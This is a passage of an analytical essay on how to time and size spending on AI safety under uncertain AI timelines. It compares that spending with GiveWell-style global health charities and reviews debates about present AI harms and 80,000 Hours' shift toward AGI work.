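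This difference shrinks if successful superintelligence would let people live for centuries. Each person who survived until 2035 would then have nearly as much to lose as in 2027, so the difference would depend mainly on how many people die in between. At the actual death rate of about 0.76% a year, 94% of people alive today would survive until 2035, and the later score would be 0.38 instead of 0.33.

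The team may do better to divide its effort among the dates than to put everything into the one with the highest score, because the first months of work on a problem usually achieve more than the last. If each doubling of effort for a date removed the same amount of risk, the best division would be proportional to the scores. The team would then give 2027 about 35% of its effort if it counted future generations, and 48% if it counted only people alive today.

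### Work that carries over and work that pays off late

*Broad Timelines* supports some extra preparation for early dates, since the world is least ready for them. Ord thinks governments, universities and charities do too little of this. But he suspects people already working on AI safety may have gone further and bet on an early date, preparing too little for a late one.

He warns that by 2035 today's leading companies may have gone bankrupt, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI laws. Safety campaigners may also have lost credibility if people remember them for predicting disaster by 2027. He therefore advises against tailoring every plan to the companies and politicians now in charge, and against public claims that would look foolish if AI came late.

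Many valuable projects also take years to pay off. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord hesitated to write his book *The Precipice* because he thought AI might arrive too soon, but he now often meets people who work on large risks because they read it. He thinks a new book would need about five years to have much effect. Since he puts the chance of transformative AI by then at one in five, the book would keep about 80% of the value it would have without that danger.

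A quick project is therefore the better choice only if it is at least 80% as good as the book. Ord notes that the best option is often several times better than the next one. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time. This guess also allows for the extra value of direct work while few people are doing it. But the discount depends heavily on the forecast. Someone who gives AI an even chance of arriving within five years should count only half the book's value.

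In the strongest reply in the comments on Ord's essay, a reader put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. The reader's main argument, which doesn't depend on these numbers, is that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less useful if AI comes early. For example, a team that builds monitors for today's models also trains people who can build better ones in 2035.

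In the example with two dates, early work scored 0.30 and late work 0.56 when future generations counted. If some of the early work still helped in 2035, part of the 0.56 would be added to its score. Early work would become the better choice once about 46% of its value carried over, or about 9% if the team counted only people alive today.

How much carries over is uncertain. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) assumed that safety research loses about 3% of its value a year, which would leave 79% after eight years. For research on the language models of 2022, they also considered a loss of about 12% a year, which would leave 38%. They thought influence over AI companies fades much faster, with a half-life of 2.8 years, which would leave about 14%. Cook spent as little as five minutes thinking about each estimate. The estimates suggest that the reply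 is convincing for general research and for training people, but weaker for personal contacts at today's companies.

### How the best time for each kind of work has changed

Ord wrote *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* twelve years before *Broad Timelines*, when AI seemed much further away. Survey respondents then gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, and he assumed that most of the danger was 25 to 35 years off. He thought people should spend the next decade mainly on building up the field and choosing its direction, and leave most research on specific risks until later.

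His main reason was "nearsightedness". People can't see a distant danger clearly, so they may spend years on the wrong problem, or on one that others would have solved anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same work done later. But an hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of work, because some recruits would recruit others.

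Ord allowed for exceptions. Some early research would show whether the danger was real and attract academics to the subject. Other research has to happen in stages, each building on the last, so adding people at the end can't speed it up. He was least certain how many years such a sequence takes.

A near arrival date reverses much of this advice. At 20% growth a year, one recruit becomes about 95 after 25 years but fewer than two after three years. Researchers are also much less likely to work on an imaginary problem, because the models they need to understand now exist. The advice still suits someone who is fairly sure AI will come after 2045, but for anyone who gives substantial weight to its arrival in the next five years, much of the work Ord wanted to leave until later has become urgent.

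### How fast to spend the money

Cook and Corlouer asked the same question about money. They modeled a single funder with about $4 billion for AI safety in 2022. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over how companies develop AI, and invests the rest. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra spending adds little at first, then a lot, then little again. They used the model to find the spending plan with the highest chance of success across all the dates when AI might arrive.

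The table shows roughly what share of the money the funder should spend each year until 2030. It gives ranges because the published figures are slightly inconsistent.

| Even odds of AI by | If safety is easy | If it is of medium difficulty | If it is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

At the time, funders spent at most 3% of their money a year. With even odds of AI by 2030 and safety of medium difficulty, the best plan did about 39% better than spending a constant 4%. If safety is hard and AI is probably decades away, the funder does better to save until there is enough money to reach the point where extra spending helps most, but if AI is close, there may be no later chance to spend it.

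Uncertainty about the date is also some reason to err on the early side. In a later extension of the model, a funder who was almost sure of a medium date gained 40% by changing plans after learning that AI was coming soon. A funder who corrected in the other direction, from an early date to a medium one, gained only 20%.

The exact percentages are not very reliable. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook and Corlouer think its biggest weakness is that it largely leaves out safety research funded by others. It also assumes that spending can't delay AI. A different model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, put the best spending rate at no more than 5% a year, even if AI arrives early. The only result the two models share is that a nearer date is a reason to spend faster.

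Cook and Corlouer's 2022 estimate of the movement's wealth, $32.3 billion, included $17 billion that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed a month later. A model with steady investment returns leaves out the risk that saved money will disappear.

Some funders have also sped up. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to AI safety and related work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. That would be a quarter of the total Cook and Corlouer thought was available four years earlier. One team plans specifically for AI arriving within a few years, while the others spread their work across different dates.

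Coefficient Giving argues that new organisations need time to hire and plan, so money given to them today is worth more than money given in two years. It approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation, but says staff time is still its main constraint. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that when it hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. This fits Forethought's view that skilled people are scarcer than money if AI comes soon. It also shows that a funder can spend far more than in 2024 without reaching the tens of billions that worried MacAskill and Taylor.

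### Saving for the intelligence explosion

MacAskill has since argued for saving much more. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and Davidson suggest that investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times as AI transforms the economy. They say most charitable money might do more good during the intelligence explosion, when it could pay for AI workers as well as people, and they don't treat the arrival of human-level AI as a deadline for giving. In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away only 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029.

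*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply on the blog of the charitable funding platform Manifund, puts the figure at 30–50%. Many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow just as fast as the money a donor saves. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of the field's money. If the donor invested it instead and everyone's investments grew tenfold, the resulting $10 billion might be 1% of the total.

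This calculation assumes that a donor's impact depends only on their share of the total. Taken literally, it means that nothing extra would be achieved if everyone had ten times as much money, which can't be right if the money could hire ten times as many researchers. The reply's better argument is that donors can't leave alignment to AI systems until somebody has paid for the work that makes those systems trustworthy.

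Both sides want to fund projects now that will make later giving more effective. Manifund thinks this describes most good projects, because donors learn from experience and new organisations need years to grow. It adds that the 2026 American elections are expected to draw $20 billion, so donors who want wise leaders in office during the intelligence explosion could spend far more than MacAskill's few hundred million dollars a year.

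The disagreement partly reflects whether people prioritize preventing takeover or improving the future. A reader of the reply noted that MacAskill thinks futures without takeover vary enormously in value, so he cares more about reaching the best ones than about preventing a catastrophe. Someone with that aim can reasonably save some money until the choices are clearer. A donor who mainly wants to keep people alive has less reason to wait, because saved money can't help prevent a takeover that happens before anyone spends it.

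Smaller donors face the same choice. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, wants to give an equal amount every year until AI makes money irrelevant, but doesn't know how long that will take. If each doubling of a year's gift does the same additional good, and the chance of AI arriving is the same every year, then the best share of the remaining money to give each year equals that chance. Ord's one-in-five chance of AI arriving within five years implies giving about 4% a year, and an even chance over the same period implies about 13%.

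That rule doesn't account for whether a dollar does more good now than later. A comment on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* gives a hypothetical example in which $1 for a favourite project today is worth as much as $1.70 for it next year. Because the donor might find a better project by then, $1.40 of uncommitted money next year would be just as good. The donor should then wait only if their investments are likely to grow by more than 40% in the year. Holders of AI shares may expect that much growth, but they would also be betting that the delay won't harm the project.

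## Whether the money would save more lives elsewhere

A donor who decides to give this year must still choose between AI safety and other ways to save lives. A government's cost-benefit test doesn't show which would save more. Jones values an American life at $10 million, so a $1 billion programme passes if it saves 100 Americans, which is equivalent to lowering each American's risk of death by 0.00003 percentage points.

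A donor who cares about people alive today in any country can save far more than one life per $10 million. GiveWell (2021) looks for the charities that save the most lives per dollar. Its estimates, last updated in November 2025, put the cost of saving a life at about $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with malaria medicine, $4,500 with payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their babies, and $5,500 with mosquito nets. Saving a life with nets costs far more than the price of one net, about $6, because most children who sleep under a net would have survived without it.

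If saving a life costs $5,000, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. With 8 billion people alive, spending the same amount on safety work matches that if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by 0.0025 percentage points, or one in 40,000. This reduction is about 85 times as large as the one the government would require. The donor's figure for a life is 2,000 times lower than the government's, which raises the required reduction, but the donor also counts the people outside the United States whom safety work would protect, which lowers it.

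The comparison works for the next billion dollars or so, but not for the $100 billion a year that Jones discusses. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, according to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, so $3 billion a year would in theory prevent all of those deaths at $5,000 each. The cost per life would rise long before that point. In an example from GiveWell, nets save a life for $5,000 in the worst-affected areas and for $8,000 in the next areas. At $8,000, the bar for safety work would fall to about 0.0016 percentage points. GiveWell directed $427 million to charities in 2025 and expects to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026, so saving the next life may already cost more than its published averages.

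### How the bar moves

Most of the people these charities save are small children, who might live another 60 years, while the average person alive today has about 40 years left. Counting lives ignores this difference, so the next table counts years of life instead, using the same death rate of one in 40 a year as the earlier life-year calculation.

| If the catastrophe comes | Points of risk that $1 billion must remove to match health charities |
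|---|---|
| In 3 years and kills everyone | 0.004 |
| In 3 years and kills half of all people | 0.008 |
| In 30 years and kills everyone | 0.008 |
| In 30 years and kills half of all people | 0.016 |
| In 3 years and kills everyone, but people would otherwise live another 1,400 years | 0.0027 |

The last row uses Bostrom's figure for how long people would live after a successful launch of superintelligence. Such long lives strengthen the case for safety work much less when the alternative is mosquito nets than they do in his model, because a child saved from malaria this year would also be alive to receive the life-extending treatments. Ignoring this would put the bar at about 0.0001 points, more than twenty times too low.

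Two smaller corrections favour safety work. An early catastrophe would kill the children the nets had saved, so a 20% chance of catastrophe within three years lowers the bar by about a fifth. Safety work may also prevent disasters that kill millions of people without threatening everyone, which the table leaves out. None of these changes moves the bar by more than a factor of about six, and estimates of how much risk $1 billion can remove differ by much more than that.

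### An early estimate

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, tried to estimate how much spending on reducing extinction risk would benefit people alive today, and knew of no earlier attempt. He started from 7.6 billion people who would each lose an average of 32.5 years if everyone died tomorrow. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly across the years, and that spending $1 billion in a year would cut that year's risk by a hundredth, from 0.01% to 0.0099%.

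By Lewis's arithmetic, $1 billion saves about 330,000 years of life, at roughly $3,000 each. He entered his assumptions as ranges, and some combinations gave much higher costs, so the average was $9,200 per year of life, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. GiveWell's charities save a year of a child's life for about $83. Lewis concluded that reducing existential risk is "good but not the best" for someone who counts only living people. It costs far more per year of life than the best global health work, but compares well with what rich countries pay for extra medical care.

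He also noted that this view gives most weight to risks in the near future. In 2018 that counted against safety work, because he thought the danger was probably lower then than it would be later. If timelines are short, it counts in favor of safety work. A 5% chance of catastrophe within five years is a risk of about 1% a year, a hundred times his figure. With his other assumptions unchanged, saving a year of life would cost about $92, close to GiveWell's $83.

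Lewis allowed for this, writing that safety work might be the best option for people who think the risk is particularly high. But his estimate still depends on $1 billion removing a hundredth of the year's risk, a proportion he took from other writers' work on existential risk without testing it for AI.

### What a dollar buys

More recent estimates are scarce and rough. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an EA Forum essay that its author calls very old work, collects several estimates of the cost of reducing existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. A donor who could otherwise save lives at $5,000 each should pay up to $4 billion for that reduction. Khorton, a forum member, arrived at a similar limit of $3.5 billion based on the lives of people alive today.

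The essay then estimates what technical safety research costs in practice. It guesses that the whole field has lowered existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points, through the work of 300 to 10,000 people over three to seven years at $70,000 to $150,000 each. Dividing the total cost by the risk removed gives a median of about $27 million per 0.01 percentage points, with a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. Even at $1.25 billion, the research would save more lives per dollar than mosquito nets.

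That result is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation assumes that the field has reduced the risk, so it can't show whether the true reduction is zero. Even the lowest guess, 0.01 points, would be a large achievement by the standard of this comparison. SoGive, which commissioned the work, thought the field might have achieved more than the essay suggests.

Rethink Priorities, a research group, uses an example in which $8–20 billion lowers existential risk by 0.6 percentage points, or $130–330 million per 0.01 points. (The essay converts this to $1.6–4 million, which seems to be a slip.) The example is meant only to show how such comparisons work. Another forum member put the cost per 0.01 points at $100 million to $1 billion, based on a gut feeling about the available grants. All these figures are below the $4 billion threshold, but most of them come from people who think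 safety work is valuable.

Hazem, a first-year university student choosing a career, estimated in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (2026) that one more junior researcher does as much good as someone who gives $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities. He assumed a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 5% cut in that risk each time the total amount of research doubles. A junior researcher would add the equivalent of 1.7 years of work to a total of about 15,000, and he counted only 30% of that contribution because someone else might have taken the job.

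His total also includes future generations, which raises the number of people at stake to about 90 billion. Counting only the 8 billion alive today cuts the answer to roughly $450,000 a year, still several times what a junior researcher is likely to cost. A month later, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that the group had put the risk at 25%, not the 0.75% that Hazem attributed to it. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources and admitted that other numbers were probably wrong too. Using 25% raises the answer for living people to about $15 million a year. The answer depends just as much on the 5%, which Hazem says he had to make up.

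Hazem also reduces the value of a donation to GiveWell to about 74% of its usual level. He reasons that if AI soon ends poverty, a child saved by the donation would have been saved anyway. This makes sense for money that a charity spends just before AI arrives, but not for money that would save a child from dying of malaria next year, because AI that arrives in 2033 would come too late.

### Reasons to prefer the nets

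Nobody can test these estimates by experiment. Researchers can give bed nets to some villages and not to others and count the deaths, but as *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* notes, a funder can't run history twice, once with a safety programme and once without. The essay suggests checking intermediate results instead. A fellowship could test whether it produces better researchers by comparing people it barely accepted with people it barely rejected. That would help a funder choose between fellowships, but it wouldn't show how much any of them lowers the risk of extinction.

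GiveWell's estimates also rest partly on judgement, and GiveWell calls them "often highly uncertain", but the uncertainty is much smaller than for safety research. In March 2024, two grants for the same malaria medicine had estimated costs of $3,500 per life saved in one Nigerian state and $6,500 in Togo, a factor of about two. The essay's range for safety research spans a factor of about 700 and leaves out the possibility that the research does harm.

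Several readers of Hazem's estimate thought the main problem was that the work could do harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the hard part is making sure the effect is positive, since exaggerated claims of progress can reassure people who ought to be worried. Michael Dickens believes that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Another reader cited Rethink Priorities' default assumptions for a small alignment project, which give it a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if it has an effect, a 30% chance of a bad one. If the bad effects were as large as the good ones, the project would on average do 40% as much good as it would if all its effects were good.

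Some safety work is still worth funding despite these doubts, because some of the estimates exceed the bar by a factor of a hundred or more and would still exceed it after a large reduction. But because of these doubts, a project whose benefits are modest but almost certainly positive, such as better security for dangerous models, may be worth more to a donor than one with a larger estimate and a real chance of speeding up AI.

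Other donors dislike long odds. Giving $5,000 to a malaria charity saves about one child on average. Giving it to an AI safety programme that is only just as cost-effective buys a 1 in 8 billion chance of saving everyone, and a programme a hundred times better offers a 1 in 80 million chance. Even $1 billion spent on the better programme would have only a 1 in 400 chance of saving everyone. A donor may reasonably refuse such a bet if they distrust these estimates, but refusing is harder to defend if they accept them.

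Another difficulty is that each extra dollar may do less once large funders arrive. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* warns that a new billionaire could pay for all plausible technical safety research, and its estimate would then need replacing. Hazem's assumption gives a rough idea of how fast the value falls. If each doubling of total spending removes 5% of a 10% risk, $1 billion removes 0.5 percentage points when total spending is $1 billion, 0.07 points when it is $10 billion, and 0.007 points when it is $100 billion. By the 0.004-point bar, safety work would beat the nets until total spending reached about $180 billion, or about $18 billion if the risk were 1%.

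A small donor's money can still help after large funders arrive, unless skilled people are so scarce that nobody can spend more money well. A small gift may also free a large funder's money for its next-best project. GiveWell describes the same effect among its own charities, where $50 for one programme often lets GiveWell move $50 to another.

### People whom AI harms now

Some critics think the money and attention should go to people whom AI is already harming. In the 2025 AlgorithmWatch position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp call for more work on discrimination by algorithms, election misinformation, the conditions of workers who train AI, and the effects of data centres on people living nearby. They accept that long-term risks are real, but object that superintelligence gets outsized attention and money while powerful systems already need rules.

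These critics object in particular to multiplying a small chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people, because this makes every present wrong look trivial. They also argue that survey answers about unprecedented events are personal opinions, and that putting them into formulas makes them look like measured frequencies. They think no benefit elsewhere, however large, can outweigh human rights. In their view, companies find talk of distant catastrophe convenient because it doesn't threaten their current business.

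The objection about false precision still applies to a case that counts only the living, though the one about endless future people doesn't. The 700-fold range above is a good example of what worries Müller and Spielkamp. They add that abuses of rights can weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against any large danger, a path to catastrophe that is hard to model. They admit that it would take more research to show whether longtermists neglect such paths.

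A donor who counts lives saved per dollar would probably rank most of this work below mosquito nets too. AlgorithmWatch rejects that measure, so the ranking doesn't refute its case. Someone who thinks a government owes its citizens fair treatment, whatever it costs to save a life abroad, has a reason to fund accountability that doesn't depend on a break-even calculation.

### Does one worry crowd out another?

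A separate objection is that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* reports that a 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break this "distraction argument" into two steps: first, that talk of extinction attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and leads companies and politicians to concentrate on the future; and second, that these effects leave today's harms unattended. They found little support for either step. Investment in generative AI did soar, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, so their influence on AI policy needn't come from talk of extinction. California's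 governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems while vetoing one on catastrophic risk.

They judge the argument "largely unsupported" but grant that some trade-offs exist. For example, a regulator worried about bias might put its effort into cleaning training data, which would do little to prevent a takeover. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so a critic might want someone else to check the evidence. The evidence also shows only that attention to present harms has held up or grown, not how much more it might have grown otherwise.

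Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this more directly in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. People read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its harm to society today, or stressed its benefits. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction, and according to the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, that concern persisted even after apocalyptic warnings. This is good evidence that talk of existential risk doesn't distract the public from immediate harms. It is weaker evidence about funding, because people can worry about both problems but a foundation can't spend the same money on both.

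The finding also raises doubts about whether extinction warnings win support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for groups that want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. If they are right, people who fear a takeover may do better to campaign alongside those who want action on today's harms.

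Some work serves both groups. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that rules on current harms may also lower the chance of extinction. An inspector with the legal power to examine a company's model for discrimination could use the same access to look for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's automated researchers reduced both social bias and deception. A donor who is unsure which danger matters more should find such projects attractive. The overlap is far from complete, though, since stopping a bank's software from refusing loans unfairly doesn't teach anyone how to contain a superintelligence.

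### How advisers and funders responded

The best-known change of priorities came from 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on how to do good with their careers. In March 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) announced that the group would put its new effort into the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The group thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought there was limited time to influence AGI before laws and customs settled. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so the change was mainly in how much it would work on other problems.

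80,000 Hours kept its older articles online but said it would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. It admitted that those subjects would suffer and that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off. It also said that not everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI.

One reader replied that a career advice group that had built public trust over thirteen years would be hard to replace. The reader argued that if AI was five years away, the world also needed specialists in nuclear weapons and disease to do their best work immediately, whether or not they believed the forecasts. The reader wanted a separate organisation for AI. The group's staff answered that work on those dangers still counted when it would help the arrival of AI go well, and that a second website would not settle what to do with their existing staff and audience.

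Other critics worried about what would happen if the forecasts were wrong. untanglerfish, a commenter on the EA Forum, proposed that 80,000 Hours promise to return to its broader work if, for example, AI models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. Another critic accused the group of treating the comparison between causes as finished. Koehler, who works there, answered that every organisation has to choose an intermediate goal. That is a fair defence of specialising, but it leaves out what evidence would show that the goal was wrong. The group had said it would look for such signs, and publishing what they are would be an easy way to reassure people who doubt short timelines.

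A large funder can avoid some of this conflict by paying for both global health and AI safety. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) announced $175 million for global health, after a commitment of $300 million over the previous three years. This raised its yearly commitment to GiveWell's recommendations by about three-quarters, while its spending on AI safety and related work is on course to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. Coefficient Giving believes, based on GiveWell's figures, that its past support for those recommendations has saved more than 100,000 lives.
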